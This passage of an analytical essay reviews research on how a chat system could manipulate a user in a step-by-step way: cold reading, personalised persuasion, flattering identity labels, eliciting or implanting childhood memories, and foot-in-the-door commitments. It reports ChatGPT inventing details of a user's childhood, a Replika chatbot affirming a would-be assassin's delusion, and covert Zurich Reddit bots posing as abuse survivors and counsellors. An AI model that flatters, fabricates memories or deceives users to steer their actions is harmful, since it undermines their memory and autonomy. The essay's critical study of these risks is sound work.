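People find a guess about themselves more convincing when they have been asked questions first, even if the guess doesn't use their answers. In *Why Horoscopes Are True*, C. R. Snyder (1974) gave people the same horoscope after asking some for their exact date of birth, some for only the year and month, and some for nothing. Those who had given more detail rated it as more accurate. A chat system that has asked someone ten thoughtful questions has therefore made its next guess more convincing.

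Cold reading is a conversational technique traditionally used by psychics and palmists. The reader starts with a guess that fits most people and watches how the client reacts. The reader softens the guess or moves on if the client hesitates, and makes it more specific if the client brightens. The client often supplies the details, which the reader later rephrases and presents as his own discoveries. Clients tend to remember the correct guesses and forget the wrong ones.

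The psychologist Ray Hyman, who wrote about these methods in *Cold Reading* (1977), read palms as a young man and came to believe in palmistry because his clients were so impressed. At a friend's suggestion, he told clients the opposite of what the lines in their hands were supposed to mean, and they were just as impressed.

Although a chat system can't see the tenant's face, it has everything she has typed and can build on whichever guess she took up. ChatGPT did much the same in the July transcript when the user told it to be more specific. Saved memory also allows what performers call hot reading, where the reader has researched the client beforehand. If a user has forgotten telling ChatGPT about a fear of failure, its mention of that fear will feel like insight. Neither method requires skill at reading people.

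People also believe readings they think a computer made. In *Dice in the Black Box* (2017), Springer, Hollis and Whittaker studied how users could come to trust a program that supposedly judged how positive or negative their writing about their feelings was, but actually responded at random. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), Lee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave 238 people made-up predictions about their own behaviour and attributed them to AI, astrology or a personality test. Those who believed one source tended to believe the others too. People with paranormal beliefs or a favourable attitude to AI found the AI predictions more valid and more personal, while more analytical thinkers were not detectably less likely to believe them.

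These studies measure whether people accept a description of themselves, but not whether the description later changes what they do, a step the sequence requires. None of the descriptions came from a long conversation with a chat system, which could adjust a poor guess until the person accepted it.

### Does knowing the person make the message stronger?

A system that has accurate information about someone can use it to choose its arguments, which is called personalisation. The best-known evidence that it works is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Nine hundred people took part in short online debates on topics that people hold weak, moderate or strong opinions about. Their opponent was either another person or GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant, which Gizmodo lists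 as gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation. Before and after the debate, participants said how much they agreed with the proposition.

In the paper's main result, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. The paper also reports this as an 81.2% increase in the odds of higher agreement. These figures are equivalent, since odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4%. Gizmodo misreported the result as AI being "64.4% more persuasive" than humans. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in odds runs from 26% to 161%, so the advantage could be modest or very large.

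But this comparison can't isolate the effect of the data, because the opponent is also a machine. That requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (September 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The estimate is a 48.7% increase in odds, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a p-value of 0.07. Converted in the same way, this estimate means that GPT-4 with the data would beat GPT-4 without it about 60% of the time, but anything from 49% to 69% is compatible with the results.

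The study's best test of whether personal data mattered is its direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the data, which leaves the question open. GPT-4 clearly beat humans only when it had the data. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports a p-value of 0.31 for GPT-4's lead without it. That contrast doesn't show that the data mattered, because one result can be statistically significant and another not even when the difference between them is small or uncertain.

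A much larger study found a real but tiny benefit. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, ran three experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with AI models instructed to persuade them. The researchers tried three ways of personalising:

- They added the participant's initial opinion, and a written explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
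- They trained models on conversations labelled with the participants' opinions, explanations and nine further facts, such as age and party.
- They used all this information to train a second model, which chose the most promising reply from several candidates.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (between 0.22 and 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, making the conversation about 5% more persuasive. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

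The two studies contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. Salvi and colleagues spread 900 people over 12 conditions, and their interval is wide enough to include both no benefit and a large one. They also report relative odds, which sound more dramatic than points on a scale. The larger study could detect a difference that the smaller one would almost certainly have missed.

The conversations may also have differed in how much participants revealed about themselves. British participants typically exchanged about seven turns with the model over nine minutes and could explain what bothered them about an issue, so even a model that started with no information soon had some. Giving it their opinions in advance would then add little. A short, structured debate gives participants less chance to reveal their views, so facts supplied to their opponent at the start could help more.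 This is a guess, which researchers could test by varying how much participants can say.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), an earlier test using written messages that readers couldn't reply to, also found no detectable benefit. Messages GPT-4 had tailored to individuals persuaded people no better than its generic ones, however many attributes it used. The paper suggests that the best case for a policy may depend little on who is reading it, or that GPT-4 may have been inaccurate about what particular groups believe. Two psychologists warned against concluding that personalisation can't work. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), since they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and expected that later work might find an effect.

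These experiments all test a narrow use of identity, in which the model knows that someone is, say, a 40-year-old conservative and picks its arguments accordingly, without changing how that person sees themselves. In the sequence, by contrast, the tenant hears that she is brave and then that brave people confront their landlords. We can't judge how well this approach works from the small effect of personalisation.

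### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested personalisation on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written replies there from accounts posing as ordinary members.

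*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's unpublished summary, describes three kinds of reply. A generic reply used only the post. For a personalised reply, a language model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. A "community aligned" reply came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. In every case the system wrote 16 drafts, another model chose one through a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it.

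The personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time and the generic ones 17%. Their confidence intervals, 13–25% and 12–23%, overlap almost entirely, so the team's guesses about the posters had no clear benefit. The community-aligned replies won one 9% of the time, and ordinary users' direct replies to posts about 3% of the time.

The gap between 3% for people and 18% for AI, which attracted the most attention, isn't a fair comparison because the human figure includes hasty comments, while each AI reply was chosen from 16 candidates. The researchers also commented on 1,061 posts but counted only 478 because the others had since disappeared, and people may delete a discussion for reasons related to how it went. The comparison between generic and personalised replies is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned posts to those conditions.

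The forum's moderators told members about the experiment in April 2025. The university stood by its approval of the study, though Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the lead researcher had received a warning. Reddit considered legal action. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published, so the summary has not been peer reviewed.

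Much of the anger was about the identities the bots claimed. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes several of the bots. One wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, with details of his age at the time and how he felt two decades later. Another wrote as a Black man criticising Black Lives Matter, a third said it worked at a domestic violence shelter, and another claimed to be a trauma counsellor. These claims gave the bots a standing that arguments alone could not, because it's awkward to tell a survivor that he has misunderstood abuse.

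Reddit later allowed the moderators to release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to analyse 1,532 of them in *How Far Did They Go?*. In 42.9% of the comments, the bot claimed a demographic, professional or experience-based identity in the first person. In 46.1%, it referred to an identity on the other side of the argument, such as the poster's politics or religion. Two-thirds of the comments did at least one of these. The paper doesn't break down the identity claims by type, so we don't know how often the bot claimed to be a survivor and how often it only claimed to work in an office.

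The 46.1% probably overstates how often the bots addressed the poster's own identity. Jaidka and Ahmed define this category as references to the other person's characteristics, but their published examples include comments that only mention teenagers, American tourists or Eastern religions. The released data also don't show which comments belonged to which condition, so nobody can use them to find out whether claiming an identity or referring to the poster's helped win deltas.

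We can learn from these bots mostly about speakers who pretend to be someone else. A chat system in the four-step sequence works with an identity that the listener already has or would like to have, so it doesn't need to pose as a survivor or a social worker.

### Telling people what they are

Older evidence suggests that describing people a certain way can change their behaviour. *Attribution versus Persuasion as a Means for Modifying Behavior* (Miller, Brickman and Bolen, 1975) compared classes of American schoolchildren over several days. Adults repeatedly told one class that its pupils were neat and tidy and another that they ought to be. The children called tidy dropped less litter, and the difference lasted after the messages stopped. The researchers proposed that lecturing children on tidiness implies they are untidy, whereas calling them tidy gives them something to live up to. But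 a class of children hearing the same praise from their teachers is very different from an adult talking to a program. With so few classes, existing differences between them may also explain part of the result.

*Motivating Voter Turnout by Invoking the Self* (Bryan, Walton and colleagues, 2011), the best-known modern study, used a much subtler method. People took a short survey before an election. Half answered questions about how important it was to them "to vote", and the other half about how important it was "to be a voter". The researchers expected the noun to make voting seem like part of who a person is, so that people would turn out to claim that identity.

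Official records seemed to confirm this. Among 88 Californians in the 2008 presidential election, 95.5% of the noun group voted, against 81.8% of the verb group. Among 214 people in New Jersey a year later, the figures were 89.9% and 79.0%. Gaps of 14 and 11 points are very large for a change of wording, since campaigns usually work hard to gain one or two. But the samples were small. With the Californians split evenly, their 14-point gap comes to about six people.

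Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *A Field Experiment Shows That Subtle Linguistic Cues Might Not Affect Voter Behavior*, repeated the test with several thousand people before primary elections in 2014. Turnout was approximately the same whether the questions used the noun or the verb. Bryan and two colleagues objected that the new study had changed the conditions that mattered. They argued that the original surveys took place the day before or the morning of prominent elections, when people cared about being voters. In low-key primaries, with some of the interviews held days in advance, people might not care enough about being voters for the noun to affect them.

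The objection is reasonable, since a label can't be expected to work on people who don't want it. Gerber and colleagues ran a second field experiment to address it and again reported no effect. In *Replicator Degrees of Freedom Allow Publication of Misleading Failures to Replicate* (2019), Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien reanalysed the data and argued that the effect was there but the other team's choices of design and analysis had hidden it. The dispute remains unresolved. Even if Bryan and colleagues are right, the effect seems to need an identity that people already value and a chance to act on it almost immediately, so a single noun in a survey can't be relied on to produce it.

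A chat system could arrange both conditions more easily than a survey can. It can find out which identities a person values, and it can ask for the act in its next message. It can also repeat the label in the person's own words, so the voter studies are a weak guide to the largest effect such labels could have. But Gerber's first experiment also included a much shorter message that simply encouraged people to vote. The researchers estimated that it raised turnout more than either the noun or the verb survey did.

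## Calling up old memories

In the second step, the chat system asks for a memory that supports the guess about the person's character. The tenant might remember standing up for a smaller child at school. If her memory is accurate, the system has only reminded her of something true. But questions about the past can also lead people to remember things that never happened. ChatGPT risked this when it retold the July user's childhood with details he hadn't given.

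### How recall goes wrong

When people remember an event, they rebuild it from what they have kept of it and fill the gaps with general knowledge, things they have heard since, and hints in the question they are asked. The psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer demonstrated the effect of such hints in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974). They showed students a film of a car accident, then asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with the word "hit". The film showed no broken glass, but a week later 16 of the 50 students who had read "smashed" said they had seen some, compared with 7 of the 50 who had read "hit".

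Imagining an event adds more detail. In one experiment, researchers falsely told 65 college students that they had spilt a punch bowl at a wedding as children. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2017) reports that 12% of the students who only thought about the event came to report some recollection of it, compared with 36% of those who pictured it with the researchers' guidance. If the two groups were about equal in size, the difference is roughly eight people, so the exact figures don't mean much.

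The person also has to forget where the details came from. Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025), in *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’*, describe an account on which someone adopts a false memory in three stages. The person finds the event plausible, builds a picture or story of it, and then mistakes that for something they experienced. Psychologists call the last stage a source-monitoring error. For example, if a chat system asks the tenant whether the child she defended was crying, she will probably picture a crying child. A month later, she may remember the child crying but forget that the system had asked about it.

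Working with a chat system seems to make such errors more likely. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports an experiment in which 184 people came up with ideas and wrote them out, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. Asked a week later which was which, they were less accurate about the work they had done with AI. They were least accurate when the AI had contributed only the idea or only the text. The ideas were solutions to set problems rather than childhood memories, but the July user produced a similar mixture when he supplied the UFO and let ChatGPT write most of the rest.

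### Lost in the mall

Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tested whether people could come to remember an entire childhood event that hadn't happened. In *The Formation of False Memories* (1995), they reported that six of their 24 participants, or 25%, developed some memory of getting lost in a shopping mall. Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 participants. The procedure took several weeks:

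1. A parent or other older relative described real events from the participant's childhood and said where the family used to shop. The researchers excluded anyone who might really have got lost in a shopping centre, according to the relative.
2. The researchers used these details to write a false story. In one version, the participant was five and ran ahead to the sweets aisle at Dunnes Stores in Charleville. The child couldn't find their mother and cried until an elderly lady helped.
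3. The participant read this story along with three true ones, believing that all four came from the relative, and wrote down whatever they remembered.
4. One to two weeks later, an interviewer went through the stories on a video call. The interviewer was friendly but pressed for details, with prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you".
5. A second interview followed after another week or two. At the end, the interviewer asked whether the participant remembered each event, and then revealed that one of them was invented.

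Trained coders judged that 15% of participants had a false memory in their first written answers, 19% at the first interview and 35% at the second. One participant remembered nothing at the first interview, but at the second described running down some stairs into a branch of Penneys and meeting a grey-haired woman in a navy skirt.

But researchers disagree about what should count as a false memory. The coders judged that only 8% of participants had a "full" memory, meaning that they substantially remembered the event. The other 27% had "partial" memories, for which a vague recollection of the kind old lady could be enough. When the interviewers asked the participants directly, 14% said they remembered the event, and another 52% said they didn't remember it but believed it had happened. Once they knew that one story was invented, 85% guessed correctly which it was. That may overstate how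 well they could recognize a false memory, because their families had often told many of the true stories, which made the false one easier to pick out.

In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin checked the transcripts of the people whom the coders had judged to have false memories for six details of the invented story. On average, these people explicitly recalled fewer than two. Being lost was not recalled by 20% of those with supposedly full memories and 58% of those with partial ones. About half described something that might really have happened, such as getting lost somewhere else. Drouin and colleagues report that Andrews and Brewin concluded the actual rate of false memories could be as low as 4%.

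Kimberley Wade, Loftus and others replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* that real memories also lose details and borrow from other occasions. Someone who uses a real fright in a supermarket to "remember" the invented one in Dunnes Stores has still formed a false memory. Murphy and her colleague Ciara Greene objected to the choice of the six details. One was the child's age, which none of the participants with full memories had mentioned, probably because people rarely give their age when telling a story about their childhood. Other researchers have planted memories that are much less likely to be real. In one experiment, 10 of 20 students came to remember at least part of a childhood balloon ride after seeing a doctored photograph of it.

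The replies are convincing on the main point, that suggestion can create memories of invented events. They don't show that 35% of people would sincerely say "I remember that", and the participants' own figure of 14% is a better estimate of that share. A similar correction followed a study that reported that 70% of students came to remember committing a crime as teenagers. When Wade and two colleagues separated remembering the event from merely accepting or imagining it, the rate fell to between 26% and 30%.

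A persuader may only need people to believe that an event happened, even if they don't remember it. Murphy and colleagues cite an experiment on false childhood experiences with food, in which people who believed the story changed what they intended to eat, whether or not they remembered it. However, the 52% in the Irish study had good reason for their belief, because they thought a parent had told the researchers about the event. A chat system has no such witness, so it would have to rely on the user's general trust in it, or on the user assuming it was repeating something from an earlier chat.

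### Recovered memories

Researchers became interested in planted childhood memories because they feared that therapists were creating them by accident. In the 1980s and 1990s, some therapists believed that their clients' problems came from childhood abuse so painful that the clients had repressed all memory of it. They thought clients had to recover the memory to heal. *False memories in forensic psychology* lists techniques that therapists have used to try to recover such memories, including direct questions about the supposed trauma, guided imagery, hypnosis and group therapy. The therapists repeated these techniques over many weeks, and sometimes for years, until a memory came.

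Loftus described one of the results in *Creating False Memories* (1997). In Missouri in 1992, a church counsellor helped a young woman, Beth Rutherford, to "remember" that her father, a clergyman, had regularly raped her between the ages of seven and 14 and had twice made her pregnant. Her father had to resign when the accusation became public. A medical examination later found that she was a virgin and had never been pregnant. She sued the counsellor and received a million-dollar settlement in 1996. Other clients recovered memories of satanic cults that murdered children, but investigators found no good evidence of such cults.

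A client in this kind of therapy went through all three stages that Drouin and colleagues describe. The theory of repression made the abuse seem plausible, and even made the lack of any memory look like a sign that something was hidden. Guided imagery supplied the scenes. By the twentieth session, anyone would have struggled to say which details had come from the client. The therapist was usually sincere, so nobody in the room had a reason to stop. ChatGPT's routine with the July user also combined an untestable claim with guided imagery.

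These cases don't show that memories of abuse are generally false. Child abuse is common, and people can go years without thinking about it and then remember it correctly. Psychologists still argue about whether people can repress a memory of trauma and later recover it intact. According to Drouin and colleagues, most memory experts doubt that this happens often, while clinicians and the public are more inclined to believe it. Critics of the mall experiments object that getting lost in a shop is too ordinary to tell us much about memories of rape. They are right that plausibility matters. In a small study included in Brewin and Andrews' review, 15% of participants accepted a false story about getting lost in a mall, but none accepted one about receiving an enema.

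### False memories after talking to a chat system

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot could mislead witnesses. The researchers showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery, about two and a half minutes long, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group went straight to a memory test. The second filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One asked, for example, about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The third group answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot that did not comment on their answers.

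The fourth group talked to a chatbot running on a language model, which the researchers had told to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. If someone answered yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot confirmed the answer, added that the footage had probably captured the robbers' vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail.

The researchers tested everybody's memory straight afterwards and again a week later. These are the shares of the five false details that people in each group remembered as real:

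| Group | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Memory test only | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On average, people accepted about 1.8 of the five details (36.4%). The paper sometimes wrongly describes this figure as the share of people who were misled.

The most useful comparison is between the two chatbots, because they asked the same questions. The leading questions produced some of the false memories. Agreement, praise and invented elaboration added about 10 percentage points to the rate, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more false memories than the survey, so merely talking to a machine doesn't seem to create many.

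Chan and colleagues emphasise that the generative chatbot caused more than three times as many false memories as no intervention. That was true on the first day, but a week later the ratio was below two, because the group that had only taken the test had nearly doubled its rate. The test itself may have misled this group, since its questions had to mention the false details to find out whether anyone remembered them. People who had talked to the generative chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than the test-only group, but much less confident in them than in their true ones.

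In a second experiment from the same laboratory, the chatbot introduced the falsehoods during an ordinary discussion. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Participants then read an honest or a misleading summary of it, discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, or did neither. Each group had 36 people, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, an article about the study on the news site PsyPost. Afterwards, participants saw ten points from the article and five pieces of misinformation, and had to say whether each had appeared in the article.

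People who had talked to the misleading chatbot falsely recognised the most points and correctly recognised the fewest. According to the paper's abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that this increase was too small to rule out chance. The test came straight after the discussion, so we don't know how long the errors would have lasted. Some participants may also have remembered a point well and forgotten only that it came from the chatbot. That would be a source-monitoring error, but a much milder one than remembering an event that never took place.

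Pictures can have a similar effect. The MIT Media Lab, where most of this group works, describes another of its experiments, in which 200 people looked at photographs and later saw either the same ones or AI-altered versions. People shown AI-generated videos made from altered photographs reported about twice as many false memories as those shown the originals again.

A chatbot can also protect people's memories. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, built one that asked mock witnesses a short series of questions soon after the event. These witnesses remembered more when a person later interviewed them in detail, probably because recalling something early helps people remember it, provided the questions don't add anything false.

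There seems to be no published experiment in which a chat system tried to give people a false memory of their own childhood. Existing experiments on chat systems and false memories used a robbery involving strangers or a news article, which participants had little reason to care about. People should be harder to mislead about their own lives, which they know far better, but studies of planted childhood memories suggest that a chat system would have some advantages. Chan and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of eight such studies, in which about 30% of the 423 participants formed a false memory. The rate rose to 46% when the suggestion included details about the participant, the researchers asked the participant to imagine the event, and there was no photograph of it. A chat system that knows where someone grew up can easily meet all three conditions.

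### "Hallucinating with" an AI

In all these experiments, one side knows the truth and the other is misled. Osler (2025), a philosopher at the University of Exeter, is more interested in errors that nobody plans. *Hallucinating with AI* starts from the idea that memory and thought can extend beyond a person's head. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address as automatically as other people would remember it, so some philosophers consider the notebook part of his memory.

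For Osler, a notebook is more a part of Otto's memory the more he trusts it, the easier it is to reach and the better it fits him personally. Chat systems do well on all three measures for someone who uses them every day. If such a system gets something wrong about the user's past, the error becomes part of how the user remembers it. Osler therefore says people can hallucinate *with* an AI, whereas the usual complaint is that an AI hallucinates *at* them by stating falsehoods. She uses "hallucinate" loosely, for false beliefs, memories and stories about oneself as well as false perceptions.

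A chat system can also answer back, which a notebook can't. Osler compares this to a long-married couple going over an old holiday together. Each adds details and corrects the other, and their agreement makes both feel that this is how it was. A chat system can give a user the same feeling, but it can't correct the user's account in the same way because it wasn't on the holiday.

Her main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who in December 2021 went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. For weeks he had discussed his plans with "Sarai", a chatbot companion on the app Replika. When he told Sarai he believed he was a trained Sith assassin, as in the *Star Wars* films, it affirmed this and told him he was "well trained".

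The case shows a chat system confirming a false story about who someone is, but Chail already believed the story before the chats. He was also seriously ill, with clinically diagnosed delusions and hallucinations. Nobody can say whether he would have stayed at home if Sarai had objected. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) notes that earlier evidence on such cases couldn't distinguish a loop, in which user and chatbot strengthen each other's false beliefs, from a delusion that would have developed the same way regardless of the replies. Osler's account describes well how a user and a chatbot could become entangled, but it isn't evidence of how much the chat system contributes.

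### True memories as motives

A chat system can influence people by asking them to recall things that really happened. In *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1991), Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked some people to describe six times they had been assertive, and others to describe twelve. Those who described six rated themselves as more assertive afterwards. Schwarz and colleagues explained that people found it hard to think of twelve examples and took the difficulty as a sign that they weren't very assertive. The tenant has to think of only one example, and if it comes quickly, she may conclude that she usually stands up to people.

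Recalling an episode can also affect what people intend to do. In *Memories of Past Episodes Shape Current Intentions and Decisions* (2010), Kuwabara and Pillemer asked students to recall particular episodes from their time at university. Students who recalled a good one expressed stronger intentions to support the university, for example by giving money. In *Using Memories to Motivate Future Behaviour* (2015), Biondolillo and Pillemer asked students to describe a memory that would motivate them to exercise. Eight days later, those who had chosen a positive memory reported more exercise than students who hadn't recalled anything. The exercise was self-reported, however, and students who had written about wanting to exercise may also have wanted to report that they had.

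Francesca Gino and Sreedhari Desai reported in 2012 that recalling childhood memories in particular makes people more helpful, which would fit the sequence closely. Harvard later found that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies, so their results need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

Stronger evidence comes from deep canvassing, in which campaigners go door to door and exchange personal stories with voters instead of reciting arguments. A canvasser seeking support for a law protecting transgender people might ask a voter about a time when others judged them for being different. The canvasser listens without criticising, tells a story of their own, and suggests that transgender people often have the same experience.

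Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably Reducing Transphobia*, tested this with 501 voters in Miami. Canvassers talked with some of them for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people, and with the others about recycling. The first group was less prejudiced afterwards, and still was three months later. The year before, Broockman and Kalla had helped expose unreliable data in a celebrated study of similar canvassing, which *Science* then retracted, so their own experiment was an important test of whether the method worked.

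Kalla and Broockman followed it with three larger experiments, reported in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters. In the experiment on unauthorised immigrants, some voters heard only arguments, while others had the same conversation with an exchange of stories added. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. The version with stories made attitudes more favourable for at least four months, but only by about 0.08 standard deviations. A change of that size would move a voter from being more favourable than 50% of people to being more favourable than about 53%.

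The exchange may persuade voters where arguments fail because they recall a memory of their own, or because they hear someone else's story. When Kalla and Broockman later compared different kinds of story in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, they found the clearest support for hearing about the experiences of someone from the group in question, and less for asking voters to think of something similar in their own lives. A chat system has no experiences of its own, so it could only pass on other people's stories or make some up.

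### What decides which kind of memory comes up

"Think back to when you were small" is an open request, and by itself it will usually bring up something that more or less happened. Whether the memory stays accurate depends mainly on who supplies the details. If the tenant describes the playground and the system asks what happened next, the details come from her. But the system is doing what the interviewers and therapists did if it tells her that the other child was crying, that she felt a fire in her chest and that she has hidden this brave girl ever since. Asking her to picture the scene or returning to it several times also makes errors more likely. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, enthusiastic agreement increased memory errors even though people had given the answers themselves.

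Adults remember very little from before they were about three. Yet *Fictional First Memories* (2018) reports a survey by Akhtar, Justice and colleagues in which nearly four in ten of 6,641 people claimed a memory from the age of two or earlier. The researchers suggested that such memories are probably built from photographs, family stories and general ideas about infancy. When a chat system asks about very early childhood, the person has little real memory to draw on, and only a parent or an old photograph could correct a mistake.

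An accurate memory can still mislead, because the system has asked only for one that fits its guess. A voter who remembers being judged for being different has learned something about how a transgender neighbour might feel, and that is relevant when thinking about the law. But what the tenant did at six doesn't affect whether she may lawfully withhold her rent.

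## Getting a stance, then an act

By the third step, the tenant has a flattering description of herself and a memory that seems to confirm it. The system asks whether people should speak up when someone treats them badly, and she says yes, as almost anyone would. When the system then suggests withholding the rent, the suggestion seems to follow from her answer, even though she hasn't promised anything and the question didn't mention the boiler.

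### Why a stated position can bind

Psychologists have three main explanations of why an earlier answer would affect a later decision. One is self-perception, Daryl Bem's theory that people often can't tell what their attitudes are by looking inward, so they work them out from what they do, much as an onlooker would. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Compliance* gives the example of someone who lets a door-to-door salesperson into the house and infers that she must have some interest in the product. In the same way, the tenant hears herself say that people should speak up and concludes that she is someone who speaks up.

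According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict, and they remove the conflict by changing whichever thought is easier to change. The tenant has just said that people should speak up, which conflicts with her plan to let the matter go. She can't easily take back what she said a minute ago, but she can still decide to confront her landlord.

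Other psychologists say people want to appear consistent to others, because someone who says one thing and does another seems weak or dishonest. On this account, the tenant may privately doubt the plan but go along with it to avoid looking like someone who doesn't follow through.

It is hard to tell self-perception and dissonance apart. In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on very dull tasks, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The students paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie but $1 wasn't, so the poorly paid students eased their discomfort by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so bad. Bem replied that the result could be explained without discomfort. He argued that an onlooker who saw someone praise the tasks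 for a dollar would assume they meant it, and that the students judged themselves the same way.

Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested the two theories against each other in 1974. They gave students an inert pill and had them write an essay that went against their own opinions. Students who freely agreed to write it usually moved towards the essay's position, but those who had been told the pill would make them tense did not. They seem to have blamed the pill for their discomfort, which left them no reason to change their minds. Self-perception theory can't explain this, since it gives discomfort no role. Many psychologists now think dissonance applies when people say something that clashes with a firm opinion, and self-perception applies when they have no firm opinion or say something close to what they already think.

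The tenant's "yes" is of the second kind. It doesn't clash with anything she believes, so she has no dissonance to reduce until she considers refusing the next request. Self-perception can start earlier, but only if she takes her answer as a sign of her character. She has less reason to take it that way if something else explains the answer, such as payment or pressure, or if answering took no effort. By that standard, agreeing that people should speak up is a poor sign of character, because hardly anyone would disagree.

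If the reputation account is right and the tenant only wants to seem consistent, her first answer should not affect how she responds to a second person who never heard it. Under self-perception or dissonance, it should still affect her, because she remembers giving it. A chat system makes both requests and has access to the earlier answer, so all three processes could operate at once. It is unclear how much people mind looking inconsistent to a program.

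Some evidence suggests that an audience matters. Burger and Caputo (2015) pooled published studies of a related tactic called low-balling, in which someone agrees to a deal and then learns that it costs more. The tactic seems to work best when people agree publicly and the cost rises only slightly. But an audience can have the opposite effect. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, describe research by Kristofferson and colleagues on small first acts of support. People who performed the first act privately tended to go on helping, but people were more likely to stop after the first act when both acts would be public. This difference may arise because backing out of a deal breaks a promise that others heard, whereas someone who has publicly supported a cause already looks good and can refuse a new request without losing much. A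 chat doesn't clearly match either case, because no other person is watching but the same system receives both answers.

### The experiments of 1966

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser gave the foot-in-the-door its name. For the first experiment in *Compliance without pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, on behalf of a made-up consumers' group. They wanted to know how many would let five or six men into their home for two hours to list all the household products they could find, with full freedom to go through the cupboards. There were 36 women in each of four groups, which differed in what had happened three days earlier:

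| Earlier phone call | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| Answered eight questions about household soaps | 52.8% |
| Agreed to answer the questions, but the caller didn't ask them | 33.3% |
| Heard about the group and its survey, with no request | 27.8% |
| No earlier call | 22.2% |

Women who had answered the questions were more than twice as likely to agree to the visit as women who hadn't been called before. The women in the second row had said yes but hadn't done anything, which is closer to what happens when a chat system asks for a stance. Only two more of them agreed to the visit than in the group that had merely heard about the survey. The gap between the first and second rows is seven people, so it could easily be due to chance. But the experiment gives no good evidence that saying yes is enough by itself.

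In the second experiment, researchers went door to door and asked people either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, a different person asked them to put a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Of the people who had received no earlier visit, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted the small sign about safe driving. In each of the other three groups, between 47% and 48% agreed, even among those who had signed a petition about California's beauty.

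The reputation account can't easily explain this, because the second visitor appeared to know nothing of the first. A specific attitude to safe driving also can't explain why people who had signed a petition about the landscape became more willing to display the sign. Freedman and Fraser suggested that agreeing to the small request changed people's general view of themselves, so that they came to see themselves as the sort of person who helps with good causes and acts on their beliefs. ChatGPT offered the July user a very similar identity, though nobody had told the Palo Alto residents what kind of people they were.

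Each group in this experiment had only 19 to 25 people, so 47% could mean just nine of them. Freedman and Fraser didn't measure how anyone saw themselves, so the change in self-image was a guess that fitted the results.

### What the later experiments add up to

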